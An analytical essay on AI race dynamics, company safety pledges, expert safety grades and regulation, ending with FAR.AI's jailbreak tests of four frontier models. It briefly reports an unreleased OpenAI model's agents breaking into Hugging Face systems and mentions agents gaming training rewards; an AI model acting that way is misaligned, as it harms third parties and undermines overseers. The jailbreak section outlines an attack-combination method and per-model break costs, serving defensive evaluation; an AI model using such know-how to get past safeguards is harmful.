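In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race in which only the winner's safety matters. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race in which each team has some capability c and chooses an amount of safety s. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is c − s, and the team with the best performance wins.

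If the most capable team's rivals are bitter enough to give up all safety to win, that team can stay ahead only by keeping its safety within its lead in capability. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is 0.33 with two teams, 0.17 with five and 0.09 with ten. With more teams, the leader's nearest rival is closer on average, so the leader has to cut more safety.

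In Polborn's model, no player has such a lead to lose, because the players are equally able and differ only in their restraint. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that everyone else stops once one team has succeeded, so only the winner can cause a catastrophe, whereas Polborn assumes that all the players end up with a product and that the least restrained one determines the risk.

Several real AI developers sell competing products at the same time, as in Polborn's model, but they differ in ability, as in Armstrong's. The number of developers therefore probably matters less than how close together the leaders are and how reckless the worst serious contender is.

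In a preliminary draft, Emery and colleagues relax two assumptions in Armstrong's model. In their two-competitor race, the weaker competitor can win by luck, and the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. Overall safety is a weighted sum of the two competitors' investments in safety, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's.

For plausible values of γ, the risk keeps rising as the loser's safety is given more weight. The loser is usually the less capable competitor, which has cut more corners to keep up. Each side also has a reason to leave safety to the other, since both benefit from it. If AI developers behind the leaders can also cause a catastrophe, a model that counts only the winner's safety will underestimate the risk.

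In Armstrong's original model, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks than teams that don't. Emery and colleagues find in their draft that this holds only when a tiny lead practically guarantees victory. When luck matters more, knowing one another's capabilities usually makes the race safer, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less. Competitors who learn that they are nearly level still cut corners, and the leading AI companies, which can compare their models on public tests, may well be in this position.

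### Finding the safer equilibrium

Polborn compares two players with ten by assuming that each group settles at the safest level it could. Like Hirshleifer, he thinks players would naturally coordinate on that level. If they don't, having more players may make things worse.

In a 1990 laboratory study, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested how well people coordinate. Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each person therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, but 70 cents if everyone chose 1. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. When the same two people played each other repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

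Nobody in these groups gained from another person's failure, and everyone would have been better off at 7. But one cautious or confused person was enough to waste everybody else's effort, and a group of 15 is likely to include one. AI developers have the same problem and are also tempted by a prize.

Unlike the people in the laboratory, who could not discuss what they were going to do, AI companies can talk, publish their plans and let others inspect them. Mengesha thinks cooperation collapses because actors are uncertain how others will respond, so each expects less from the rest and contributes less itself. A public promise could reduce that uncertainty if others believed it.

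### What happened to the promises to pause

The leading AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models and what they promise to do if a model becomes dangerous. The safety levels in Anthropic's 2023 policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models outstripped its safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

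According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and some of them cite conditions that depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. This is a reason to treat its judgements with caution, but anyone can check the wording of the companies' frameworks.

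*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them measured the risk from their own models partly against what competitors had released. The table shows how four companies' clauses on this changed over time, with Anthropic's latest wording taken from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

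| Company | Earlier position | Later clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: might loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | July 2026: of its recommendations for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| OpenAI | 2023: no such clause | April 2025: if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
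| Google DeepMind | 2024: no such clause | September 2025: may adjust security if a model is much like public ones "that have weaker security applied" |
| Meta | No framework before 2025 | February 2025: a model reaches the critical threshold only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" |

The companies may have changed some of this wording since. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

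Under Meta's clause, if a careless rival has already published a model that could do the same harm, Meta's model is no longer essential to that harm, so its official danger level could fall even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions. OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. This would stop OpenAI from matching the least careful rival, though its safeguards could still end up only slightly stronger.

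Anthropic gives almost exactly Polborn's reason for its change. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would be less able to study how to make AI safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and it is clear that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

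Neither promise covers a careless competitor that is close behind, which is the case Polborn's model is about. For cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". But the second promise might make the safer equilibrium easier to reach, because other developers could expect Anthropic to match them if they are careful. For that to work, they would need to show convincingly that they are being careful.

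### When a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse

The argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous model is already available, another one adds little risk. Williams and colleagues examine the conditions this argument requires.

Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is dangerous and has weaker safeguards, which is hard to do from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was not yet sure whether even its own model had passed the threshold for stronger protections. Rivals may also keep their safeguards secret, so a company could easily underestimate them and lower its own without good reason.

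Even if the company is right about its rival, a second poorly protected model can make misuse easier. A terrorist might not know which model is the most dangerous and may use the best-known one. Switching to another model can take skill and hardware, especially if the other model is open-weight. A terrorist might also combine two models that are good at different things.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. If one company's model gives people dangerous medical advice, a second company that drops its safeguards puts its own users at risk too. The same is true of loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of such an event, which together carry roughly twice the risk of one. A rule that treats the least careful developer as having already set the total risk could be reasonable for some kinds of misuse but badly wrong for accidents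 at a company with millions of users.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each of six companies lowers its safeguards a little after looking at the others. Each change may seem negligible next to the existing risk, but it then becomes part of the baseline for the next company's decision. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor has killed more passengers.

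### Is competition the real reason?

The clauses fit the theory well, and some of the people involved gave competition as the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Regulation is the most obvious way to restrain a reckless competitor, so this is part of the same explanation.

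However, a company that wanted to save money would probably say the same things. Safeguards are expensive and take time, and blaming rivals is more attractive than admitting to wanting to sell the product sooner. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others race ahead, had "not yet arisen", so no particular rival had forced its decision. Competition could still be the cause, because in Polborn's model it is enough to expect recklessness from others, but the claim is hard to test without a particular rival to point to.

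Another explanation is that the original promises were badly designed. Anthropic came to regard fixed lists of required controls as too rigid, and it has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated AI research because the threshold was so hard to define. A policy from 2023 plausibly needed rewriting by 2026. This could explain why Anthropic replaced its fixed safety levels with more general arguments about risk, but not why the new promises depend on what competitors do.

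Large projects can also keep taking risks out of momentum. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the American bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If the race had been the only reason for the risks, the project should have stopped taking them then. AI companies could likewise have other reasons to keep going even if their competitors slowed down.

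Polborn's basic model predicts that all the players will end up equally careful, but that hasn't happened. The Future of Life Institute's grades for nine companies still ranged from C+ to F in July 2026. Perhaps the companies with the worst grades are too far behind for the leaders to treat them as serious competitors, or perhaps carefulness has rewards that the model leaves out.

### Companies that slowed down alone

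Two of the largest developers accepted delays in 2026 without waiting for the others. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, after an unreleased model had got into outside systems. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

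In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, mostly from the teams that build its models, to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if progress was poor by January.

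A player in Polborn's model would never pause as OpenAI did, because holding back alone gives up a chance of winning without reducing the risk. The most likely explanation for OpenAI's pause is that a company has to investigate its own accidents, repair the damage and explain itself to customers and governments, which it doesn't have to do for other companies' accidents. This gives even a selfish company a reason to be more careful than its least careful rival, but only about accidents it would survive. If a catastrophe killed everyone, it would make no difference to the company whose fault it was.

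Carefulness may also be good for business. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after its announcement, which would be surprising if investors thought that six weeks could lose the race. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors may have been reacting to those.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how a careful company could make the others more careful. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead. He has an obvious interest in believing this, since it justifies staying in the lead, and he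 admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

In the models, competitors follow the least careful among them, whereas in Amodei's account they follow the most careful, at least where good practice attracts staff and customers. Both could be true of different safety measures. Rivals will probably copy an easy safeguard that impresses recruits more readily than a six-month pause that might lose them the lead. The measures that matter most for preventing a catastrophe could well be among the more burdensome ones.

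So far the voluntary delays have been short. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days. The gap roughly indicates how much more restraint a leading company would accept if its rivals had to do the same than it would risk alone.

For anything longer, the companies want to move together. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all supported the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. None has committed to going first. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. If all of them mean it, they are in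 the same position as the people in the laboratory experiment, who would all have earned more if everyone had chosen 7 but didn't trust one another to choose it.

Getting the least careful developers to take part matters more than further promises from the most careful. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that xAI, which received an F from the institute, joined the leading companies in signing a voluntary White House accord on audits and board oversight. But an accord that a company can ignore without penalty doesn't change what the company gains from being reckless. The government was considering making the accord binding. A binding limit on the most reckless competitor would also remove the others' best reason for lowering their own standards.

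## What company documents and expert grades show

Anyone who wants to restrain the least careful developers must first identify them. Outsiders can't watch the companies at work, so they rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves and on experts who grade it.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest set of grades is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether employees can safely report concerns. The staff then gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, six of them academics and one the founder of a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

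The reviewers graded companies in the domains they knew about, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). They judged each company against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
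|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
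| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Letter grades make some small differences look large. The lowest passing grade, a D-, starts at 0.7, so xAI fails and Alibaba passes, although their scores differ by only 0.22 points. The largest gap between companies ranked next to each other is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic is eight times safer. Whether a big, careful company adds more risk than a small, careless one can depend on whether the big company is 50 or 500 times safer per run, and we can't tell which from letter grades.

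### Where the companies differ, and where they all do badly

The grades vary most on governance and accountability, from a B for Anthropic to an F for four companies. Much of this domain concerns whistleblowing, which matters because employees may be the only people outside management who know that a safety test went badly. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers also marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

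The companies also differ clearly in how they assess risk. Anthropic had eleven biology and chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with weapons, and concluded that the model needed strong protections. Meta judged that its Muse Spark model posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and a moderate or lower risk with them. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable results for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai published GLM-5's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it as a measure of ability rather than danger.

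The leading companies got only a C+ here. The reviewers complained that almost no company lets truly independent experts check its safety evaluations, and that some companies pay the outsiders who test their models.

All nine companies do badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade is a D+, and six got an F. According to the reviewers, even the top three have no explicit strategy and scored higher mainly because they do more safety research and support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

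If the reviewers are right, the most careful companies are only slightly better prepared for a loss of control than the rest, and they probably run far more AI. This weakens the case for blaming a loss of control mainly on the least careful developers.

The current harms domain includes two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use. The reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its model and an American strike on a school in Iran. Amodei replied that he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Alibaba and Z.ai deny American allegations that they support the Chinese military. These issues matter a great deal, but they are weak evidence of how likely a company is to lose control of an AI system.

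### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve safety frameworks that AI companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. They took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). They gave less credit for saying a company "may" do something than for saying it "will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

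Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian company, with a median of 18%. The table shows the five companies that also appear in the index, plus Cohere.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
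| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades more practice. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so even Anthropic could improve a lot by borrowing from its rivals.

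Some gaps are industry-wide. No framework commits its company to a process for discovering kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and most don't mention a senior executive in charge of risk.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, makes the same twelve frameworks look better because it records whether each one covers a topic, not how well. All twelve address accountability, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave them a median score of only 20% for governance. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. xAI's framework sets conditions for halting a release but not development, so it might stop xAI from selling a dangerous model but not from building one and using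 it inside the company.

A low score can reflect a deliberate choice rather than an oversight. Cohere chose to leave out the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, on the grounds that research into how likely this is remains immature. The research is immature, but that is a poor reason for having no plan.

### Three failing grades with different causes

On paper, xAI looks more careful than DeepSeek or Mistral because it has a safety framework and tested Grok 4.1 for biological, chemical and cyber abilities. The framework describes the risks fairly well, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the same marks as Google DeepMind's for identifying and analysing them. But it commits xAI to doing very little about those risks, and its 5% for treating them was the lowest of all twelve frameworks.

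The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed danger threshold to a release decision, nobody with clear authority to make that decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also failed on current harms, after reports that people had used Grok to mass-produce child sexual abuse material and to make fake nude images of real people, including minors.

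xAI's promises have not held up well either. A draft of its framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, despite having promised to share them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them. But a limit that disappears soon after a model exceeds it can't restrain anyone.

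DeepSeek got an F more because it disclosed little than because it broke promises. It has published no safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and it didn't sign the Seoul commitments. Some reviewers found little to evaluate on governance, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The F also reflects DeepSeek's poor results on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run themselves. When the institute chose which companies to grade in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten for capability, which limited how much its carelessness could add to the risk. It has since released a stronger model, V4.

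Mistral, a French company, promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so two years later. Its models perform badly on safety benchmarks, and the reviewers found its leaders more dismissive of frontier risks than those of any other company. Mistral seems to take few precautions because its leaders think the danger is small. xAI also takes few precautions, although Elon Musk, who runs it, told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all".

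The remedies therefore differ by company. DeepSeek could raise its grade by publishing whatever safety work it already does. xAI has published a framework but would need to give somebody the power to enforce it. Mistral's leaders would probably need persuasion or a legal requirement.

### How much Chinese developers publish

Like DeepSeek, other Chinese developers publish little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of the models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine of those results came out at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

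The count makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because it starts in 2021, when models were too weak to be very dangerous, and gives minor releases as much weight as flagships. A similar count for American companies would also make it more informative. Still, only nine models had a published safety result by launch, so anyone deciding at launch whether to use one of the other 848 had to do so without one.

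The researchers acknowledge that the companies may have tested their models privately. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also tests models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises most of the results. The companies and the government may therefore know which models are the least safe, while the people who download them do not.

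A count of test results would also miss some signs of safety work. In October 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's methods for stopping its agents from gaming their training rewards. Both are reasons not to assume that a test wasn't run just because its results weren't published, though neither shows that the companies are careful overall.

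### What the companies have signed, and which laws bind them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve that had done so by December 2025, while Williams and colleagues counted thirteen. The European Union (EU) has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The G7 group of rich democracies invites companies to publish detailed reports on their safety practices.

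| Company | Seoul commitments | Public framework | EU Code of Practice | G7 report | Binding rules on catastrophic risk at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes | US state laws |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes | US state laws |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes | US state laws |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Declined | No | US state laws |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | No public stance | No | None nationally |
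| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | No public stance | No | None nationally |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | No | US state laws |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | No public stance | No | None nationally |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | No | EU AI Act |

Whether a company signed safety commitments is a poor guide to its grade. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code but came last, while Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth.

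Mistral has the lowest score despite being based in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers its models in the EU, so Mistral faces no tougher rules there than OpenAI does. Companies that sign the code must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas California requires large developers to publish theirs. Mistral could therefore have given regulators a framework that the index's reviewers never saw. If so, it would still have broken its promise in Seoul to publish one.

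California's SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and an Illinois law requires independent audits. The reporting rules go beyond the policies of even the second-ranked company, OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement of its own to notify any outside body about serious incidents.

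Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. That is very little for a leading AI developer. The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break.

All five American companies in the index have published frameworks, and none of the other four has. SB 53 can't be the main reason, because all five had published theirs before it took effect in January 2026. The law does make it harder for them to abandon their frameworks altogether, as opposed to weakening them.

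Chinese developers face heavier penalties than SB 53 imposes, but for different failures. The government can fine them up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, or suspend their services. China's binding national rules cover matters such as illegal content, personal data and the labelling of AI-generated material. None explicitly addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai could obey them all and still get an F for risk assessment. A draft standard in Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangers, but it would require developers to test only for help with cyberattacks.

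### Do low grades mean carelessness?

The Future of Life Institute admits that it's hard to tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. The current harms domain offers a partial check because it relies less on disclosure and more on recorded incidents and benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- there, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta, so Z.ai's and Alibaba's low overall scores may come largely from missing documents. DeepSeek and Mistral did badly even in this domain, which makes missing documents a weaker explanation for their low scores. The reviewers warned, however, that passing these benchmarks shows little more than basic competence.

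The ranking is uncertain for companies that disclose very little, because their private practices could be better than their grades indicate. Grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance depend most on what a company reveals about itself. If Mistral's private practices deserved a C in all four, its overall score would rise from 0.33 to about 1.5, which is higher than Meta's. Nothing suggests that Mistral is this careful, and its leaders' public remarks suggest that it isn't.

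The top five companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, were also the only ones to answer its survey. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also helps a company's grade because it gives reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered the survey for every earlier edition but not this one, and its grade fell from a D in the December 2025 edition to an F.

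Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Of the nine chief executives, only Zhang Peng of Z.ai has signed it, and his company got a D-. If the reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the survey and the statement together could change a company's overall score by at most 0.14 points. That is more than enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, but not enough to lift Mistral above Meta.

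Grades can also be too high. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had implemented most of the safeguards in their frameworks, but the institute had no way to check. Stelling and colleagues had the same problem because they scored what each framework promised, not whether the company fulfilled those promises. They ranked Anthropic's framework first, but they scored a version from before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

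The index doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely reveal this. This is its most serious omission for the question of careless holders, since even the top-graded company's model could be stolen and end up with the least careful holder. According to METR, eleven of the twelve frameworks promise some protection, but a promise isn't evidence that a determined thief would fail.

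The grader, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral either. It campaigns on AI risk, and some of its reviewers hold strong views. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment on the institute's website. Reviewers with these views are likely to grade every company harshly, especially on existential safety. They have less obvious reason to favour one company over another, so the companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades.

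SaferAI's scores put the five companies that appear in both studies in the same order as the index, except that Meta comes slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because SaferAI supplied the index's indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence on them. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, before ranking the company third, with a score of 24%.

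A good grade for documents and testing doesn't rule out a serious accident. OpenAI had the second-highest overall score in the index, whose evidence ends about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time. The reviewers did notice this weakness, and the index recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it began.

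## How far safeguards against misuse differ in controlled tests

Outsiders can check what a developer says about its safeguards by attacking its models and counting how often the safeguards fail. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, tested four leading models this way in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a reliable way past the safeguards would cost over a hundred times as much for the most resistant models as for the least resistant.

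### Why a refusal may not stop an attacker

Misuse follows the weakest-link rule most closely because attackers can choose which model to use. FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will try others until one helps, unless he first gives up, settles for something less harmful or attracts enough attention for security staff to catch him.

How much the stronger models protect everyone therefore depends on how many attackers drop out before they find a model that will help. Suppose an attacker tries four equally capable models in random order, and two of them would help him. If he never gives up, he always succeeds, even if one of those two is fixed so that it refuses. If he has a 50% chance of giving up or getting caught after each refusal, he succeeds 71% of the time, and fixing one of the two models lowers this to 47%. Attackers who persist are probably more dangerous than those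 who give up.

People with good reasons for their requests already switch models when one refuses. The engineers investigating the Hugging Face break-in turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused to help. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers preparing FAR.AI's test used open-weight models to rate draft requests for harmful information because closed models often refused.

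Terrorists can do the same, and some are persistent. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, mentions Cambridge research on Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria. The group's members use language models in their work on explosives, and its cells teach one another how to get round the models' safeguards.

### Four models under the same attacks

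Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They used each developer's own API, so the developer's filters and monitors could work as they would for any customer.

A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers built theirs from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on the team put together another 500.

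They then tried to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests, reviewed by outside experts, that had little or no legitimate use. The other half stated a harmful purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all of the 360 requests, so even the weakest model's safeguards would usually stop someone who simply asks.

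An attack succeeded on a request only if the model complied, stayed on the subject and supplied at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. A cruder test would also count the friendly answers with nothing dangerous in them that some models now give. A jailbreak was *universal* if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one field. To save money, the researchers tried each jailbreak on eight requests per field, then on 24, and went on to all 72 only if it had worked on at least half of the requests in both earlier rounds.

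| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The cost is the average amount an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search, corrected for redundant jailbreaks. For the two models where none was found, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, and they may have no universal jailbreak of this kind. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices.

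The gap in dollars is imprecise even as a comparison. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, a sixth of Gemini's rate. But the estimated cost is at least fifty times Gemini's, so part of the difference probably comes from other factors, such as what each developer charges per query. Other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

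Skill made a bigger difference than money. For Grok, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. An experienced attacker could therefore expect to break either model within a few tries in at least one field.

The researchers tested all four models under nearly identical conditions. They tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and limited it to shorter answers, but the limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of its answers. They first screened the two strongest models at a lower reasoning setting, which usually makes a model's safeguards easier to break, so the lower setting can't explain why their safeguards held.

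AI models graded the answers, and human checks of 600 answers suggest that the counts of successful attacks are too low. The graders counted 2% of failed attacks as successes but missed 24% of successful ones.

FAR.AI announced that a $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every field, but in the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in any one field. In biology, the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for the later Grok 4.5. Gemini was also much harder to break on biology requests than on chemical, nuclear or explosives requests.

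The two weak models' safeguards are strongest in biology, which is reassuring because an engineered pandemic is probably the most likely way for misuse to kill more than a million people. But the graders missed about a third of the successful misuse attempts in biology, more than in any other field, so these two models may have failed more often than the results show.

### Whether existing defences would close the gap

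FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. To meet it, a model must resist attacks like the ones in the test, so that no known or easily found version of them reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. If a model fails the standard, attackers can break it with methods that other developers already defend against, though a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure.

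FAR.AI claims that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including monitors that read a model's reasoning, monitors of its internal activity, and separate filters on requests and answers. An attack that gets past one layer may fail at the next.

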